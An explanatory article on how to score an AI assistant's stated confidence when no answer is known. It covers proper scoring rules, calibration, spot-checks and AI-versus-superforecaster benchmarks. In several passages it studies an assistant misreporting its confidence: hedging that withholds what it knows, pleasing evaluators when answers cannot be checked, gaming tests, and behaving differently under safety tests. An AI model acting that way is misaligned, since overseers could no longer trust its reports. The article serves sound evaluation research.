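# Scoring AI confidence on questions that lack ground truth

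## What a confidence score needs and what is missing without an answer

Scoring AI confidence without ground truth means judging the probabilities an AI system gives to claims that nobody can yet mark right or wrong. Ground truth is an independently established answer. Statisticians and weather forecasters have long known how to score a probability when such an answer exists. But AI assistants also give probabilities that a theory will hold up or that a line of research will work, and the usual methods require an answer that these questions don't have yet.

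Suppose a research team finds that a language model behaves better in safety tests than in ordinary use, and asks an AI assistant why. The assistant suggests that the model recognises the tests without ever writing that it does, and gives this explanation a 70% chance of being right. The team has no known answer to check it against. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced the same problem when it used interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings, to look for unspoken test awareness and unspoken negative emotions in its own models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, points out that such questions have no known ground truth. Anthropic therefore hedged most of the examples in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each model.

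### Scoring when the answer exists

The assistant's 70% is a confidence report, meaning the probability an assistant states for a claim or for its own answer. Scoring it requires two inputs, a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The confidence can come from the probabilities a model computes for its words, from a number it states, or from hedges and refusals, and these can differ. Users see only the text, so they rely on the stated number. Even when developers have both inputs, they seldom publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

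The most common formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A stated probability of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

The formula owes its standing to the fact that an assistant expects to do best under it by stating what it believes. Let q be the probability the assistant believes and p the one it states. By its own reckoning the claim is true with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and false with probability 1 − q, at a cost of p². Its expected score is

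q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated confidence p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals the assistant's belief q and positive otherwise, so the assistant gets the lowest expected score by stating what it believes. An assistant that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.25 if it states 90%.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring the assistant by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct and reports a probability of p, its expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, so it would do best by claiming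 certainty.

The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, takes the logarithm of that same probability, which makes it strictly proper. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where higher is better. Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The two proper rules differ in how they treat extreme reports. The assistant that believes 70% but states 99% loses about 0.08 in expected score under the Brier rule and about 0.78 under the logarithmic rule. If it states 100% and the claim is false, the Brier score is 1, its worst value, while the logarithmic score is minus infinity. The logarithmic score therefore suits cases where false certainty is the main worry, but one such error can outweigh the rest of a long record.

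### Calibration, discrimination and honesty

A Brier average combines two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that among claims given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a calibrated assistant that inflated every report by the same amount would become miscalibrated without changing its AUROC. An assistant that states 70% for everything and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its reports are also not informative, meaning that a reader learns nothing from them beyond the base rate or an already public forecast.

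Honesty differs from both. A report is honest if it matches what the assistant believes, whether or not the belief is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for plain answers: a truthful answer states what is true, and an honest one states what the system finds most probable. A system can always answer honestly, even when it does not know enough to answer truthfully.

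*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's accuracy by comparing its belief with the ground truth, and its honesty by comparing its statement under pressure with its belief. Among 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Measuring honesty this way requires no ground truth, but it does require access to the model's belief. Ren and colleagues used a working definition, under which a belief is the answer a model gives when it isn't pressured to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Whether language models have degrees of belief is still an open question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that they do, but warn that the experiments used to measure such beliefs may not track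 them even if they exist.

An assistant can report its confidence honestly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it judges 100 proposed explanations, believes each with 90% confidence and says so. If only 60 hold up, its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. Suppose a second assistant has the same beliefs but states 60% every time because its training favoured modest numbers. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but every report misstates what it believes.

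This does not contradict the proof. By its own beliefs, the second assistant should have expected a score of 0.18 from stating 60% and 0.09 from stating 90%, so misreporting lowered its expected score. It came out ahead only because its beliefs were wrong. Proper scoring gives an assistant a reason to be honest before the answer is known, but a good score afterwards is only weak evidence that it was honest. The score is even weaker evidence against misreporting on just a few questions, since those would hardly change the average.

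### How an answer can be missing

All of this assumes that an answer eventually becomes available. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward reports that nobody can verify, and sorts the questions by who can observe the fact and when. Research claims need a slightly finer division, because the remedy depends on why the answer is missing.

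Often the missing answer comes later. A company that wants to know next quarter's demand for a product will know it after the quarter ends. Such a forecasting question resolves, meaning it receives an official answer under rules fixed in advance, and a proper scoring rule then works as usual. New instruments can also provide the answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It remained a hypothesis until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position.

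Other answers come too late to matter, since some long-term forecasts will resolve only after everyone who asked is dead. Lehmann also describes a worse case, in which the event itself eliminates the reward. A manager asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt, but can pay her only if it survives. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected penalty under the Brier score is (1 − q)p², because she is not scored if the firm fails. She minimizes this penalty by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Questions about global catastrophes have the same problem.

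An answer may also exist only for the option that somebody chose. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who will hire one of two developers based on forecasts of how likely each is to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and the manager pays experts for improving the forecast of whoever gets the job. One expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she reports them honestly, the manager hires B, whose forecast she has not improved, and she earns nothing. If she reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and pays her for the ten-point improvement. An AI assistant rewarded in the same way for forecasts about two research directions would have the same incentive to misreport.

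Chen and colleagues proved that such a market can make honest reporting strictly best if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The manager draws the option at random, with odds that may heavily favour the leading option, and divides each score by the probability of drawing that option. This removes the expert's incentive to influence the choice, but it makes scores for unlikely options very large, and the manager's possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Reports that steer decisions may also change the outcome itself. A prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called performative, and it is a fixed point if it is accurate after its own effect is counted.

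Other facts can be observed only by the respondent, or can no longer be observed by anyone. Lehmann's examples are a patient's side effects in a drug trial and the scene of a crime after the event. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty for training with an imaginary weather assistant that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can reward correct answers about all three, but the reports omit sunshine. The assistant may be able to infer whether the sun shone, but the developers cannot make any reward depend directly on it.

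A deeper problem with the 70% explanation is that researchers have no agreed test of what would make it right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes how several distinct features inside a model can each appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. More data of the same kind might not identify it either. Open-ended questions often pose a similar problem, since many different replies can be acceptable and somebody has to decide what counts as correct before any formula applies. The best available response may be to test explanation methods on easier cases. *Would this change your answer?* proposes using questions of the same form whose answers are known, because a researcher can find them by altering the prompt and rerunning the model. A method that fails on these questions deserves little trust on the hard cases. Success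 is evidence that a method will work on the hard cases only to the extent that the causes researchers can check by changing a prompt resemble the ones they need the method to find.

### Checking a few reports at random

Missing answers are less of an obstacle when they can be obtained but are expensive. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentive for honest reporting even if a check is unlikely. If each report has a chance c of being checked, and unchecked reports receive no penalty, the expected Brier score is c times the earlier expression, so its minimum stays at p = q. A funder could ask for the probability that each of ten studies will replicate, pick one at random, then repeat only that study and score its report. Researchers who study paid crowd labour call this spot-checking, which *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) defines as comparing reports with ground truth on a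 small fraction of questions.

The incentive works only if the respondent doesn't know which reports will be checked and cares only about the average score, not how much scores vary. The chance of a check must also not depend on the report. Suppose the funder repeats only the studies that the assistant rates above 60%. An assistant that is 70% confident can then report 60% and avoid any penalty. Dividing each score by the chance of a check, as in the hiring example, fixes this as long as every report has some chance of being checked.

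Errors by the checker also affect what the assistant should report. Suppose a replication gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, whether or not the claim is true. An assistant that is 70% confident in the claim then expects a positive verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and gets its best expected score by stating 66%. The scoring rule still elicits an honest probability, but it is now the probability of a positive verdict rather than the probability that the claim is true.

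A small chance of a check is enough only when an honest answer takes no effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often to check when careful judgment does take effort. In their running example, students grade one another's essays. With some probability a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student grader's reward depends on whether the two grades agree; otherwise the grader receives a fixed amount. The smallest sufficient probability is the effort, measured in points of reward, divided by the extra reward a careful grade earns when checked. If a student would give up 2 points to avoid careful reading, and careful reading earns 10 more points when checked, the staff must check at least one grade in five. The teaching assistants' grades may be noisy but must be unbiased. Gao and colleagues report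 that such a system worked well over three years in a large class.

They also asked whether it helps to score the unchecked grades against those of other students. In the schemes they examined, this never lowered the number of checks needed to make careful grading the most attractive option for everyone, and it could raise that number. If all the other students grade by length or neatness, a student scored against them benefits from doing the same, so the checks must also outweigh that incentive.

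Random checks cannot cover questions that nobody is able to check. An assistant might answer honestly when a replication is possible and otherwise say what pleases its evaluators. Friedl and colleagues proved that training that rewards only observed behaviour cannot rule this out with certainty, even if all the feedback is correct.

When a question has no known answer, researchers need something else to score confidence against. The most direct method is to score the assistant on forecasting questions that resolve later and judge its other reports by that record. Researchers can also have it predict the results of experiments that haven't been run, then run them. A later expert conclusion can serve as a proxy outcome, an observable substitute for the missing answer, and so can forecasts by other people or models, such as a group average. Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps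 predict other respondents' reports. The related Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that prove more common than respondents collectively predicted. Coherence tests check only whether an assistant's probabilities for related claims follow the laws of probability, so they need neither an outcome nor other respondents.

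## Calibrated confidence that carries no information

Calibration is a weak test even when all the answers are available, because an assistant can pass it by stating the base rate for every claim. Suppose 30 out of 100 research claims will turn out true, and the assistant gives each of the 100 a 30% chance. A laboratory could not use these reports to decide which claims to pursue.

### What the Brier score adds

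The Brier score does penalise this lack of discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out. Group the claims by the probability the assistant gave them. For each group, let w be its share of all claims, p the stated probability and q the fraction that is true. Let b be the base rate, the fraction of all claims that is true. Then

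Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b),

where the sums run over the groups. The first term is calibration error. The second is discrimination, which grows as the groups' true rates move away from the base rate. The third is the uncertainty in the claims themselves, which the assistant can't influence.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. First, the average score within a group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by the same algebra that shows honest reporting is best. Second, the average of q(1 − q) over all groups equals b(1 − b) minus the discrimination term, because sorting claims into likelier and less likely groups leaves less variation within groups.

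The assistant that always states 30% has no calibration error and no discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A second assistant states 90% confidence in 20 of the claims, of which 18 are true, and 15% in the other 80, of which 12 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)², or 0.09, which lowers its Brier score to 0.12.

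The AUROC measures the same difference by comparing each true claim with each false one. The 30 true and 70 false claims form 2,100 pairs. The second assistant gives the true claim a higher probability in 1,224 of them, the same probability in 852 and a lower one in 24. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 1,650 divided by 2,100, or 0.79. A value of 1 means perfect separation. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

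| Probability given to the 20 and the 80 claims | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 15% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.79 |
| 60% and 22.5% | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.79 |
| 15% and 90% | 0.563 | 0.090 | 0.683 | 0.21 |

The last row shows why the discrimination term needs to be paired with another measure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the term measures only how far apart the groups are and ignores direction. An assistant whose confidence is completely backwards therefore gets a perfect score on it. The AUROC and the calibration error both reveal the reversal.

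The uncertainty term is also a useful benchmark because it equals the score an assistant would get by stating the base rate every time. An assistant beats it only if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The constant forecaster has to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing it. Their forecaster states a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before the next forecast. If it can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

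The guarantee fails without randomness. An adversary who knew the forecaster's rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Low forecasts would then always be too low and high ones too high. If the forecaster randomises, the adversary may know the odds of each forecast but has to choose the weather before seeing which one is drawn.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could calculate each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Over many days these forecasts would be calibrated, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with finitely many strategies, then implies that a single randomised strategy keeps the forecasts close to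 calibrated whatever the rainmaker does. Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, so a thousand forecasts guarantee an expected gap of at most ten percentage points. Several journals rejected the calibration result because they thought it could not be true.

A tester might respond by also requiring calibration on subsets of days. The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days, but it fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Adding checks catches more patterns, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer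 program could carry out.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to almost any practical test. He assumed that the test ends after a finite number of forecasts and rarely fails someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass any such test just as reliably by using a randomised strategy. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved a similar result for tests based on an infinite record, as long as a true expert always passes and the test meets a mild technical condition.

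These theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test and gets regular feedback. An assistant that judges a thousand open research claims in one sitting learns no outcomes, so it couldn't use Foster and Vohra's strategy. The strategy may also be too hard to compute. The 2011 survey describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general method. Language models are therefore unlikely to be gaming calibration tests in this way, but a calibrated record still does not establish that a forecaster knows anything.

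In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that testers should use the Brier score instead, since randomising cannot produce discrimination. But a Brier score has no fixed pass mark. If the 100 claims were unpredictable beyond their 30% base rate, 0.21 would be the best score anyone could expect. According to the 2011 survey, testers can use proper scoring rules to rank two forecasters on the same questions, but they cannot certify one forecaster unless they already know how predictable the outcomes are.

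### Tests that can catch an ignorant forecaster

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, avoided these results by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never happen. For each theory, the tester specifies a set of outcome sequences that would make it fail. The theory gives this set zero probability, so a true theory passes. But the sets are spread widely enough that, however the forecaster randomises among theories, some sequences are certain to make it fail.

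Olszewski and Sandroni guarantee only that an ignorant forecaster can no longer be sure of passing, not that it is likely to fail. A theory can also pass without being close to the truth. A human expert could hardly write out a theory with forecasts for all the histories that the proof requires. A tester can rerun a language model on invented histories and record its forecasts, but could cover only a tiny sample of those required.

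It also helps if the tester starts with her own beliefs about how the outcomes arise. With the test in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), she can then separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability, as judged by those beliefs. However, the test rejects some informed experts in cases where she would soon have learned the true probabilities herself.

### Comparing experts and offering them contracts

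Comparing two forecasters can reveal ignorance that a calibration test misses. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster stays calibrated when the claims are grouped by the other's forecasts. The constant forecaster gives every claim 30%, but the claims that the second assistant rates at 90% come true 90% of the time, and those it rates at 15% come true 15% of the time, so the constant forecaster fails this check and the second assistant passes.

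Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that the earlier impossibility result no longer holds when a test compares two experts and one of them knows the true probabilities. Their test can then identify the informed expert, unless the other's forecasts are close to the truth. If neither expert knows the probabilities, both can pass a comparative test with false forecasts. Comparing two assistants trained on much the same text may therefore show only which one is less ignorant.

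Some contracts are designed to make ignorant experts decline to forecast. The contract in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) pays each expert their rival's Brier score minus their own, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to earn at least the bonus. An ignorant expert might think the true probability is either 20% or 80%. Their safest forecast is 50%, which is 30 percentage points off in both cases. Against a rival who knows the true probability, they would lose 0.3², or 0.09, on average before the bonus. If the bonus is 0.05, they expect to lose 0.04 overall and should refuse the contract.

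The contract works even with a single outcome, but only if the ignorant expert judges contracts by their worst case and believes that the rival might be informed. Two ignorant experts who agree on a forecast would both collect the bonus.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find things out. It proves that if experts cannot learn anything after signing, every contract that all experts would accept also attracts charlatans. If experts can learn at a reasonable cost, a simple contract deters some charlatans. Under this contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs.

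Suppose the payment is 45 and the penalty is 100. There are two possible outcomes, and two rival theories each give a different outcome a 75% chance. A charlatan who cannot choose between the theories has a 50% risk of the penalty and expects to lose 5. An expert with the same doubts can run a pilot study that identifies the right theory three times out of four. This cuts the risk to 37.5%, for an expected gain of 7.5 before the cost of the study. But a charlatan who is sure of one theory sees only a 25% risk and accepts the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that every contract fails to deter charlatans with some beliefs.

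For AI assistants, this suggests testing whether their confidence improves when they can search or run experiments. The contracts would be harder to transfer, since an assistant that has to answer every question has no chance to refuse.

### How well language models separate right from wrong

Language models do better than the constant forecaster on questions with known answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROCs clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. One study in the review reported an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, about the same as the AUROC of the assistant that states 90% and 15%.

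To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of answers right and has an AUROC of 0.71. If the model withheld its least confident answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, it would also withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 39 out of every 75. That loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. A different spread of confidence could change these simulated results. The AUROCs in the review come from tasks such as answering medical questions and writing biographies, and correct and incorrect answers may well be harder to tell apart for open research claims.

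ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models. Some required mental simulation or exact arithmetic, others the recall of a particular word in a book. A quarter were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

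A model that is usually right can easily beat a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. By varying its confidence, it scored about 28% lower than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 that a constant 70.5% would have scored. The model and the volunteer had almost equal Brier scores, but the model's was mainly due to being right more often, while the volunteer was better at judging which answers to doubt. One volunteer's result is little evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows why a Brier score should be reported alongside accuracy.

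A model could achieve some of this discrimination just by recognising that a question is hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' confidence reflects their own abilities. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, accepting only yes or no, and then compared the models in pairs. If confidence does reflect a model's own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't.

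Differences in confidence between models correlated only weakly with differences in performance, and the correlation disappeared once Moran and Whiting accounted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The link between confidence and performance also collapsed without the questions on which all the models agreed. One model's confidence was about as good a guide to another model's performance as to its own.

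Moran and Whiting read the models' reasoning and found that mathematics only appeared to be an exception, because some models had solved the problem before reporting that they could. That is a sensible approach to an exam question, but it isn't available for a research claim that nobody can settle on the spot. Yes-or-no answers also discard any finer knowledge a percentage might convey, so the study doesn't rule out subtler self-knowledge. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of a model's reasoning predicted success better than the model's own verdict, so the reasoning contained information that the verdict left out.

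### When hedging withholds knowledge

An assistant may state 50% because it has no useful evidence, in which case the report is honest, or because it has learned that people object less to moderate numbers. Under a proper scoring rule, this second kind of 50% worsens the expected score, but most users never calculate one, and no single outcome can prove a 50% forecast wrong.

Once answers exist, calibration error reveals hedging that only moves reports towards the base rate. In the third row of the table, an assistant believes 90% and 15% but moves both reports halfway to the base rate. Its AUROC and discrimination stay the same, but its calibration error rises because claims it rates at 60% come true 90% of the time. Foster and Hart give a starker example. Rain falls every other day, and a forecaster says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days. The forecaster sorts the days perfectly but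 has a calibration error of 1/16. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day has no calibration error and no discrimination.

A user with a long enough record can recover the lost information by reading each 60% as 90%. Foster and Hart proved that the user can also make this kind of correction while the record accumulates. If the user replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the calibration error, whatever process generates the outcomes.

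Still, reports that are too close to the middle don't establish that an assistant is holding back. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Average confidence (88%) exceeded average accuracy (79%), but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%; on the easiest versions, they tended to be underconfident. Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too little to changes in difficulty, which would produce middling reports without any intention to withhold.

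On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, the rate for blind guessing, although they were right far more often. They may have recognised the type of question and honestly reported what they thought their chances were.

Scores can't always show that an assistant is withholding what it knows. Suppose an assistant can tell the 20 strong claims from the 80 weak ones but states 30% for all of them. It gets the same calibration error, discrimination and AUROC as an assistant that knows only the base rate, and no analysis of those reports and outcomes can tell the two apart. A tester would need another way to elicit the knowledge, such as asking the assistant to choose ten claims to fund. If nine of the ten came true, the assistant could evidently have done better than stating 30% for every claim.

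Without answers, a tester can measure only the spread of an assistant's reports, because calibration error and discrimination both depend on how many claims in each group are true. If the assistant gives every claim the same probability, its reports cannot separate true claims from false ones. A wide spread proves much less, since random numbers can also spread widely. For a calibrated assistant, the variance of the reports equals the discrimination term, so a tester could estimate discrimination on open questions from the variance alone, but only by assuming, without being able to check, that calibration measured on settled questions carries over to open ones.

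Asking an assistant the same question repeatedly offers a partial check. Yona and colleagues propose that an assistant's expressed uncertainty should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A tester can measure that likelihood without knowing the right answer. An assistant that names the same mechanism in 48 of 50 fresh attempts but always says it is unsure would fail this check. For open research questions, though, the mismatch is hard to interpret, because an assistant can consistently pick the same explanation as the best of ten and honestly give it only a 30% chance of being right.

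## Forecasting questions that resolve later

When a question will be answered later, researchers can record an assistant's probability now and score it once the answer is known. Several organisations do this continuously for AI systems. The main comparison with expert humans is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024.

### From a question to a score

The question writer has to define in advance what will count as a yes. "Will AI change biology?" cannot be resolved, because people could keep arguing about the answer. A ForecastBench question from September 2025 was whether Wikipedia would still list the swimmer Summer McIntosh as world record holder in the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October. It specifies an event, a date and a source, so a computer program can resolve it.

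*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of riots and protests. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from platforms like Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or publish forecasts. They resolve when the platform settles them.

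Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and a new round starts every two weeks. The organisers fix the questions ten days before the deadline. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. A program checks every night which questions have resolved and computes the Brier scores.

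The original design provisionally scored forecasts on open market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast, which served as a proxy for the outcome. This gave quick feedback, but a forecaster who was right to disagree with the crowd would score poorly until the crowd came to agree or the question resolved.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score depends heavily on which questions the forecaster answered. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). For a market question, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price.

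Suppose the market gives one event a 90% chance and another a 50% chance, and both happen. The market's Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25. Forecaster A answers only the first question and says 85%, for a score of 0.02. Forecaster B answers only the second and says 60%, for a score of 0.16. A has the better raw score, but B ranks higher after adjusting for the market's scores, because B beat the market by 0.09 and A did slightly worse than it.

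For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's general skill, a question's difficulty and noise. The institute can then compare forecasters who never answered the same question by linking them through other forecasters. If A beat B by 0.02 on the summer questions and C beat B by 0.01 on the winter ones, the model ranks A ahead of C by 0.01. This works only if B was equally good in both seasons. Language models know less about current events as their training data age, so the institute leaves them out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

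The links matter because, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the human experts and the newest AI systems have no questions in common. In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment is a clear improvement, but it still only estimates how the experts and the newest systems would compare on the same questions.

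The leaderboard shows the result as a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average adjusted score. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was a proper scoring rule, but corrected this after readers pointed out that it is not. With a single question, the index amounts to the probability an assistant gave to the actual outcome, so the assistant has an incentive to claim certainty. This incentive shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the report with the best expected score is already close to the honest one. The conversion doesn't change rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores first.

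### The comparison with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, and the median of their forecasts is the benchmark's human standard. In October 2025 they still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5.

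By July 2026, the superforecasters' lead over AI systems had nearly gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference real. It was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time a named system had done so.

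A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small sample can also produce one. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, and these counted for half of their overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot, that new outcomes could shift the results, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable every month. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

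Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its description of the human round is fair. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and did not revise their forecasts, although they usually do a lot of both discussion and revision. However, the median of 39 forecasts is normally more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. The human standard is therefore stronger than a typical superforecaster but weaker than a practised team.

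A forecaster's published index score can change even when its adjusted score does not. In April 2026, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. Most of that reversal came from the drop in the superforecasters' index score, although their adjusted score had not changed. The institute adds back the average difficulty of all resolved questions before converting scores to the index, and that average had risen by more than a third.

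The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions. It then combined the forecasts of the Pros and those of the chosen bots separately, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

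On such a question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability for that outcome was about 18% lower than the Pros'. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) in spring 2026. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

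*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points in the summer tournament (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, cites that result as a reason for changing his mind. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

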